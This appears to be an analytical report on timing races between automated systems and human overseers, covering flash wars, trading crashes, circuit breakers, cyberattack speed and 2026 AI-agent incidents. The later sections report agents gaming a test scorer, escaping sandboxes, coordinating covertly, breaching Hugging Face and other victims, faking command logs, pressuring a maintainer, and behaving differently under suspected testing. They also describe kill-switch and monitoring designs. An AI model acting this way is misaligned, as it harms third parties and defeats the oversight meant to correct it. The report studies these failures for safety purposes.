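The danger grows when both sides rely on automatic responses. Suppose two countries have automated air defences along a shared border. Each program has five levels of response: tracking aircraft, aiming radar at them, jamming their signals, preparing missiles and firing. Each program takes four seconds to respond, and always goes one level above the other side's current level.

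Both programs are tracking aircraft when a faulty sensor makes one aim its radar. Four seconds later, the other starts jamming. The first prepares its missiles after eight seconds, and the second fires after twelve. A supervisor who needs 100 seconds to intervene cannot prevent this. Apart from the faulty sensor, everything works as designed, and each side could describe its rule as defensive.

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton call such a conflict a "flash war" in *Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They compare it to the US stock market crash of May 2010, in which trading algorithms amplified a fall in prices. They argue that a system built to win each engagement may escalate even when this leads to a wider war. Requiring human approval may not prevent the escalation, because a commander with only minutes to respond to an apparent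 invasion may simply accept the system's advice.

Human intervention can also make things worse. In the border example, stopping the first program within eight seconds would end the exchange, because the other program only goes one level higher. But a commander who first looks at the screen after twelve seconds sees missiles coming and may order a much larger attack in return. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, the day after the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The pilot of a US F-16, warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

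Attempts to slow a crisis carry their own risk. In the CSIS wargames, players who knew about the rival's AI considered attacking the systems that helped the rival make decisions, to give people time to respond. The rival could easily have taken this for the start of a larger attack. Other players worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice.

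Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a circuit breaker that would pause or scale back both sides' attacks if a conflict grew too quickly, while leaving surveillance running. A treaty would require the breaker, and measurements such as the number of combatants and the spread of fighting would trigger it. They acknowledge that no central authority controls a battlefield as an exchange controls a market, and that an aggressor might win what it wanted without triggering the breaker. Each side would also need to know that the other had not secretly disabled its breaker.

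No known war has started in this way, so the case for the danger relies on reasoning and analogy. CSIS doubts that it is likely, partly because wars are rare and an algorithm trained on past events would usually predict something less serious. CSIS also expects that a person would almost certainly be involved. The argument about predictions is reasonable for software that estimates the chance of war, but it does not apply to a defensive program that reacts to a radar signal without making such an estimate. A person's involvement helps only if there is time to act.

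### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

AI could also make a crisis safer. CSIS argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence, and that accounts of accidental escalation often overlook this. An early-warning centre might use AI to compare satellite and radar data within seconds, so that its officers have more of the half hour to question an alarm.

Such tools can save considerable time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before them, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In those proportions, a team with ten hours to study one target would spend 9.7 hours gathering data and 18 minutes analysing it. If AI made the gathering ten times as fast, the team could spend nine hours analysing that target, or keep to 18 minutes of analysis per target and cover nearly eight targets in the same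 ten hours.

Commanders have to choose between using the time AI saves to strike more targets and using it to review each target more carefully. The target counts from Iran suggest that they used much of it to strike more. This may be hard to resist during a war, because it is easier to report the number of targets than the mistakes that careful review prevented. A faster rival can use up the remaining time. If AI saves a government ten minutes of analysis but its rival's new weapons arrive ten minutes sooner, its leaders have no more time to think than before.

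Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify weaknesses in human judgement. An early-warning tool would therefore help an officer like Petrov more by showing him which independent sensors disagreed with the alarm than by giving him thousands of possible responses.

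## Automated trading: crashes, losses and circuit breakers

Financial markets have a much more open record than armed forces do of what happens when people and machines act on the same thing at different speeds. On an electronic exchange, people and programs trade through a shared order book, which lists the prices at which they offer to buy and sell. The exchange usually handles orders one at a time, so the result of each order depends on which others arrived before it. Exchanges keep detailed records of these orders, which regulators can obtain after something goes wrong.

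Most of the programs in this record followed fixed rules and were not AI in the modern sense. The record is therefore better evidence about the effects of speed than about how AI agents will behave.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US stocks and futures, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

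At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Such a rule can speed up selling when a market is in trouble. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program tries to sell 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

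At first, fast trading firms and other buyers absorbed the sales. Some of them sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000. At 2:45:28, the order book had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

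At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the contract's price steadied and soon began to rise. But many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because of customers' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

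The trading records do not support the claim, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper on "flash wars", that high-frequency trading algorithms were the primary drivers of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three previous days, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour. The fastest traders may still have made the fall worse by trading as usual, since they tended to trade just ahead of price changes.

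During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. This allowed offers to buy to build up before an auction set a new price. The pause did not depend on anyone understanding the crash, which would have taken a person longer than five seconds.

CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with starting the recovery. The exchange had an interest in saying so, and prices might have recovered anyway, but the timing supports its account. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short after major news.

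### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of a trading program for 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, the firm installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the installation. On that server, the switch would start the old function, which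 would send orders without a limit.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., which gave Knight a harm window of 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. By then, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the program and described an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so nobody acted on them before the market opened.

Once the market opened, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account, but that account held trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

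Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse by allowing the old function to start there too.

Knight could have stopped the losses without understanding the fault. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. These positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt at the $2 million limit could have acted within about a second.

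A rule already required brokers to have controls of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, but their review mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

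### The race for speed

People at Knight were trying to stop a program, but much of modern trading is a contest between programs in which people are too slow to take part. When news changes the value of a share, offers already in the order book are briefly out of date. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.02. The firm's program tries to cancel the offer while rivals' programs try to buy at the old price, and the exchange acts on whichever message it handles first.

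Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

They found an average of 537 races a day in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's. Small random delays inside the exchange's computers then reversed the order, which is close to a race condition in the original computing sense.

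The average race was worth only about £2, but firms that post prices charge investors more to cover the risk of losing these races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about £5 for every £100,000 traded, or about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and estimate that ending the races would reduce a standard measure of trading costs by 17%. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation, and London in 2015 may not be typical of markets now. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders arriving microseconds apart in CME data and considers races the leading explanation. The exchange's public data cannot confirm this because they do not include failed attempts.

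In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two payment companies. A firm that does not invest in speed loses money to faster rivals, but if every firm invests, they all pay for the equipment and compete away the gains. The waste comes from competing over the last few microseconds, not from automation itself. Aquilina and colleagues note that the change from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly reduced trading costs.

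### Auctions instead of a race

Making all firms equally fast would not end the race. If ten firms react to the same news at the same speed, the one with the outdated offer has only a one-in-ten chance of cancelling it before another accepts it. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, therefore propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them in an auction at a single price.

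Within an interval, it makes no difference which order arrives first. The firm offering a share for £10.00 has until the auction to cancel. A rival that is 10 microseconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in roughly the last 10 microseconds before the auction. If news came at random, that would happen about once in 10,000 times. Even then, if several rivals are fast enough, they must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.02.

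Some evidence comes from Taiwan, where the stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading in March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) studied the exchange's 100 largest companies, comparing them with Korean shares to separate the effect of the change from that of the Covid-19 pandemic. Losses from outdated offers rose after the change, as the theory predicts, and so did overall trading costs. For the less heavily traded Taiwanese shares in the study, other savings cancelled out the increase.

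Aldridge objects that batch auctions delay new prices, because nobody can trade between auctions. She cites a 2026 study of the same change in Taiwan, which found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. Both studies may be right, since they concentrate on different shares. Neither closely tests the proposal by Cramton and colleagues, in which the interval between auctions would be one-fiftieth as long as Taiwan's.

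*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that exchanges earn more when people trade more, and trading volume rose in Taiwan after the auctions ended. An exchange may therefore profit from a race that costs its customers money.

### How circuit breakers help and how they can backfire

Batch auctions remove a reason to be fast, while market circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. They responded to moves in the whole market, and the 2010 crash showed that individual shares could collapse without triggering them. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved by 10% within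 five minutes. Under the current US market-wide rules, falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

A breaker can also encourage people to sell before it halts trading, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor must raise cash today. If she waits an hour for prices to recover, she expects to gain 1% if trading continues but lose 3% if a halt stops her from selling in time. If the chance of a halt is 10%, waiting gains her 0.6% on average (0.9 − 0.3), so she waits. If the chance is 40%, waiting loses her 0.6% on average (0.6 − 1.2), so she sells now. Her sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, which gives other investors more reason to sell.

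China's stock market circuit breaker may itself have caused selling in January 2016. Under a new rule, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, prices reached the 5% limit and then fell to the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. The same happened on 7 January, and regulators suspended the rule. Bad economic news could also have caused the selling, so these two days do not prove that the breaker did.

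In March 2020, the US breaker halted trading on four days, and the market did not reach the 13% limit on any of them. This fits the idea that widely spaced limits are safer, because when trading resumes, investors have less reason to fear that the market is about to close. But the two countries had different investors and different news, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

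The length of a halt also matters. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that the exchange shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that long pauses kept them from adjusting their holdings during a sell-off. Analysts warned that the change could expose investors to larger price swings.

### AI agents in trading

Regulators are now considering how trading programs that can learn might change these problems. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee did not report that any model had done so.

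The selling program of 2010 followed a rule that an engineer could read and test against a falling market, but an AI agent's response to an unfamiliar crisis is harder to predict. Aldridge describes agents built on language models as a third wave of automation, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading. These agents can already search for goods, negotiate and pay with little human involvement. She notes that developers have created standards for agents' payments and identities, but not for deciding which agent gets something scarce. If the first agent to ask gets it, agents could start competing on speed too.

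### What other fields lack

Circuit breakers work in markets because an exchange can stop everyone at once. If a firm halted only its own program in a crash, its rivals would keep trading. The exchange can also measure trouble simply, by calculating price changes immediately, and its records show who did what and in which order. Few other fields have such a central authority.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. They cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010, although they let most of Knight's trades stand. Other harms, such as a radiation overdose or the theft of a file, cannot be reversed in this way.

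A pause in trading is usually safe. Investors may lose money while they wait, but they keep their shares. But stopping a program that is flying an aircraft or intercepting a missile could itself cause a disaster, so such a system needs a safe way to stop or hand over control before anyone can rely on a circuit breaker.

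## Cyberattacks and incidents with AI agents

Cyberattacks are timing races that the defender may not know have begun. A stock exchange can stop every trader at once and check afterwards who did what, but a company under attack can usually do neither, because intruders ignore orders to stop and hide their activity. In 2026, AI companies' own agents also broke into other organisations' systems, sometimes long before the victims found out who was responsible.

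Every such race includes a detection delay, which lasts from the first sign of an attack until someone who could respond notices it. A reaction delay follows, while that person works out what is happening, decides what to do and puts the decision into effect. The intervention time is the sum of the two delays.

### How fast attackers move

After breaking into one computer, an intruder usually tries to reach others on the same network. Security firms call the time this takes "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It described this as a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

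A defender who isolates the first computer before the intruder moves to others has only one machine to repair. A supervisor who needs 100 seconds to intervene would have plenty of time to stop the average intruder but would be too late to stop the fastest. This assumes that an alert reaches her as soon as the intruder gets in.

CrowdStrike attributes the acceleration to AI, but a shorter average time is not enough to establish this. The company also reports that intruders now move through trusted accounts, which could save them time with or without AI. It has an interest in attributing the acceleration to AI, since it sells AI-based defences and urges security teams to become faster than attackers.

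Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and then hand their access to another group, which may steal data or demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, from the Google-owned security consultancy Mandiant, reports a much steeper fall in the median time between the break-in and the hand-off, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

Kutscher explains that the time fell to 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the second group can start as soon as it connects. The figure does not measure the speed of AI or show that anyone, human or AI, now plans an attack that quickly.

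Hand-offs are also uncommon. They occurred in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware.

Mandiant sells services for dealing with cyberattacks, so it benefits when companies worry about them. But Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures, and that AI did not directly cause that year's breaches.

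### Two weeks before anyone notices

As attackers sped up, defenders took longer to notice them. Kutscher reports that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false identities.

Fourteen days is almost 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. This ratio is rough, because the two figures come from different firms and different sets of cases. Still, a company that discovers an intruder after two weeks gains little by reacting in five minutes instead of thirty.

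Discovering the intruder sooner could save far more time. Help Net Security reports that intrusions lasted a median of about nine days before discovery when organisations found them themselves, and 25 days when someone outside told them. Some of this 16-day difference may arise because victims are more likely to miss attackers who are harder to find.

Reaction speed matters most when the defender gets an early warning. In the ransomware case, the victim had about 70 minutes to remove the first infection before the second group started work. Security staff often treat such an infection as routine, but Kutscher advises treating it as a sign that a more serious attack is coming.

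### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds what the company's staff noticed and when they acted.

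OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents on a shared software service and began leaving messages there.

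About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many recognised that it went beyond their assigned task. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The break-in was therefore not a first-move race.

The table sets the agents' actions beside what people noticed or did. Times are in UTC.

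| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a test gain administrator access to the software service | OpenAI's responders investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable | Responders discover the takeover, replace the service and block the known weaknesses; OpenAI resumes testing |
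| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI does not intervene |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | OpenAI does not intervene |
| 11–12 July | Agents obtain internal data, run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator access | OpenAI does not intervene |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
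| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems, OpenAI said publicly that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

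Wijk and colleagues had raw records from about 1,300 agents, which is unusually good evidence. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and let OpenAI remove confidential information. They did not assess the company's safeguards or its response, so the reported timing of its alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

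The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to respond came about 199 hours (more than eight days) later. Responders then took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests, less than 3% of the time since the first extraction. Hugging Face had ended the attack six days before the alert, so even an instant response to it would have come too late to stop the attack.

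In the hours after the alert, the slow reaction still allowed agents to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. Some of these secrets belonged to the company's security monitoring tool, so a slow reaction to one alert can make the next attack harder to detect.

Torreggiani and colleagues write that the agents opened unauthorised channels in May but that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July. According to OpenAI, however, its staff had seen parts of the activity at least three times before then. In May, a team observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and its message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping it.

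Responders took the compromised service offline the same day, 5 July. But the incident response leaders did not understand what the message board meant, and testing resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

On 27 June, the responders had two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and enough information to investigate further, but they misjudged the danger. Better sensors or faster engineers would not have helped much. An alert only technically ends the detection delay if the people who receive it do not understand what it shows. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have triggered a response sooner.

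A simple rule might have compensated for that misjudgement. For example, OpenAI could have required every test to pause if an agent gained administrator access to anything outside its sandbox (its isolated test environment). Someone other than the people running the test could then have decided whether to resume. False alarms would delay research, but pausing a test is usually safe.

### How Hugging Face responded

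Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used an AI system to sort through security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. The safeguards were meant to slow attackers but had delayed the investigation, and Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

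It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Its disclosure, published on a Thursday, says it detected the attack earlier that week, although the attack began the previous Saturday. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face cut off access on Monday, so it would have detected the attack on Saturday.

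One possible explanation is that the system flagged the attack on Saturday but nobody took charge until Monday. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change suggests a weekend delay but does not prove one.

If the detection came on Saturday, reaction time mattered a lot, because the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A responder who stopped them within an hour could have prevented much of this, but one who started on Monday could do little more than limit further damage and clean up.

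### A reviewer who had time to check

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer caught the code, and the institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

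Software projects normally hold an outsider's changes until a maintainer accepts them, which keeps a human in the loop. The agent could write the code in seconds but still had to wait, so the reviewer did not have to be as fast as the agent. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents could keep working while people investigated an alert.

The fake accounts show how an agent might get around this protection. If it cannot act before the reviewer does, it can try to rush the reviewer or convince them that other people want the change. Volunteers maintain many software projects and may find such pressure hard to resist.

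One success is also weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch such code. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the less obvious defects in an agent's work, even though the agent had not tried to hide them. If a reviewer caught 90% of malicious submissions, an agent that made ten independent attempts would still have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Requiring approval gives reviewers time to check the code, but they also need the skill to recognize what is wrong with it.

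### Victims who learned months later

Some victims took months to learn what an AI agent had done. Torreggiani and colleagues recount that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare portal in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

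In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that police objected to the two months it took to detect and report the incident.

Such delays can combine two failures. A company that does not know what its agent did needs better monitoring, while one that knows but waits to tell the victim needs a clearer duty to report and someone responsible for reporting. The dates in the Medicare case do not show how much each failure contributed to the delay.

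Telling the victim quickly can matter even after the agent has stopped. An organisation whose passwords have leaked can change them only once it knows, and a police force that receives a false tip may waste time on it. Hugging Face staff had already replaced two stolen credentials by the time OpenAI got in touch, but another victim might have left such credentials in use.

Outsiders sometimes notice incidents before the AI company does. Torreggiani and colleagues mention researchers who found that OpenAI agents had accessed a public United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, working around a filter meant to block them. A company that counts only the incidents it finds itself will underestimate how many occur and how long it takes, on average, to detect them.

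### What OpenAI's 35-second halt covers

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research models. Its *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, presents the system as part of a wider set of protections.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. AI monitors check a model's reasoning and actions, and either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

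The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI aims to make it immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary halt mainly wastes time. The system covers all of OpenAI's work on its most advanced research models, and the company's public services have separate arrangements.

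The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job, so they exclude the time it takes for a monitor to detect the problem and for a person to understand it and decide. OpenAI's plans after the break-in set separate targets for some of these steps. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. If on-call staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work.

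At these limits, an intervention would take just over an hour from the first flag, with the halt itself taking about 1% of that time. On 19 July, this would have stopped the tests by about 13:04, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. But an hour is more than twice the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports. Even the 35-second halt would have been too slow to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

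Stopping the model also does not undo what it has done. A program that an agent has started on another computer can keep running, and stolen passwords still work until someone changes them. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The 35 seconds do not include this clean-up or the time it takes to warn a victim.

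OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, better monitoring would have made a bigger difference than a faster halt, because staff could have taken several hours to respond and still acted before the breach. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what had happened, so a different kind of misbehaviour might not trigger the same alerts.

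The monitors also need reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. All the cases they saw were small tests, and the deception seemed aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors.

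For now, the agents' written reasoning may be a better source of warnings. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed their attempts to tamper with the records quite openly, with no apparent effort to disguise that reasoning. A monitor that reads it could catch plans before the agent acts on them, so the reaction would start earlier. This advantage would disappear if future agents learned to hide their plans.

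### Whether reduced safeguards explain the incidents

However, OpenAI and the UK institute had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages between those agents. In its later experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise other systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and controls that its customers use. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

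This is good evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger from an ordinary customer's agent. It is less reassuring about the safety of running the tests, because the victims were real. An AI company that turns off one protection relies more on the others, and in July the barriers meant to keep the agents off the internet failed.

A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. If the reduction had applied equally to each of the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found the credentials that made the attack possible. On the other hand, the agents probably achieved more by sharing discoveries than they would have alone. A few scattered agents might never have found one another, so the danger could have fallen more than a hundredfold.

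Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work, where someone might give an agent a broken link or ask it for a file that no longer exists. OpenAI traces the earliest of these episodes to 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not open. It tried to break through the restriction instead of reporting that it could not finish.

Torreggiani and colleagues note that three developers besides OpenAI (Anthropic, Meta and Google) have also reported security tests in which their own models broke into outside organisations' systems. Agents in everyday use can also act faster than people can stop them, even when they are not attacking anyone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected incidents of this kind, such as the deletion of the Meta director's emails.

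### Newer models that suspect a test

Newer models appear to misbehave less. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026). When the UK institute replayed its July incident, newer Claude models also attacked less often than Mythos 5.

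But the newer models' outputs also mention more often that they may be in a test. The UK institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one set of tests. If signs of a test cause a model to behave well, it may behave differently when those signs are absent.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 of 100 runs, and misbehaves in three of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate of misbehaviour is 3% whether or not it suspects a test. But if all three cases come from the four runs in which it suspects nothing, the rate in those runs is 75%. Researchers need to measure the rate separately for each group, and because one group has only four runs, they would need many more runs to get a reliable answer.

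The UK institute found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This suggests that, at least for Mythos 5, the belief that nobody could get hurt was not the main reason for the attacks. The newer models may have learned to behave better, or they may be better at recognising when testers are looking for bad behaviour.

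Records of real use would help distinguish these explanations. Companies could compare how often agents cross the same kinds of boundaries in tests and in ordinary work, using monitors that the agents do not know about. If the rates were similar, low scores in tests would be more reassuring. This comparison would work only if companies detected most of what their agents did in ordinary work, and the delays of 2026 give reason to doubt that they would.

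## How the risk can be estimated

Records of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show how people lose timing races but not how often, because companies rarely report the dangerous actions that people stopped in time. To estimate its own risk, a company has to break the risk into parts that it can study separately. Engineers have estimated the risk of human error in nuclear power plants this way since the 1970s, and much of their method also works for AI agents.

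### A method in six steps

Suppose a company's AI agents pay its suppliers while employees watch for mistakes and can cancel payments. To estimate the risk of losing a timing race, the company can take six steps:

1. List the actions that could do serious harm.
2. Estimate how many times a year the agents would attempt each one.
3. Estimate the harm window for each action.
4. Estimate *m*, the chance that the action escapes notice altogether.
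5. Estimate *L*, the chance that people who do notice the action intervene too late.
6. Estimate the damage each time nobody stops the action.

The chance of failing to stop an action is *m* + (1 − *m*)*L*. If *m* is 10% and *L* is 40%, people miss 10% of the attempts and are too late for 40% of the other 90%, so they fail in 46% of cases. Multiplying this by the number of attempts and the damage gives the average annual loss. The table uses invented figures:

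| Action | Harm window | Attempts a year | *m* | *L* | Damage each time | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill twice | A week | 200 | 10% | 5% | $2,000 | $58,000 |
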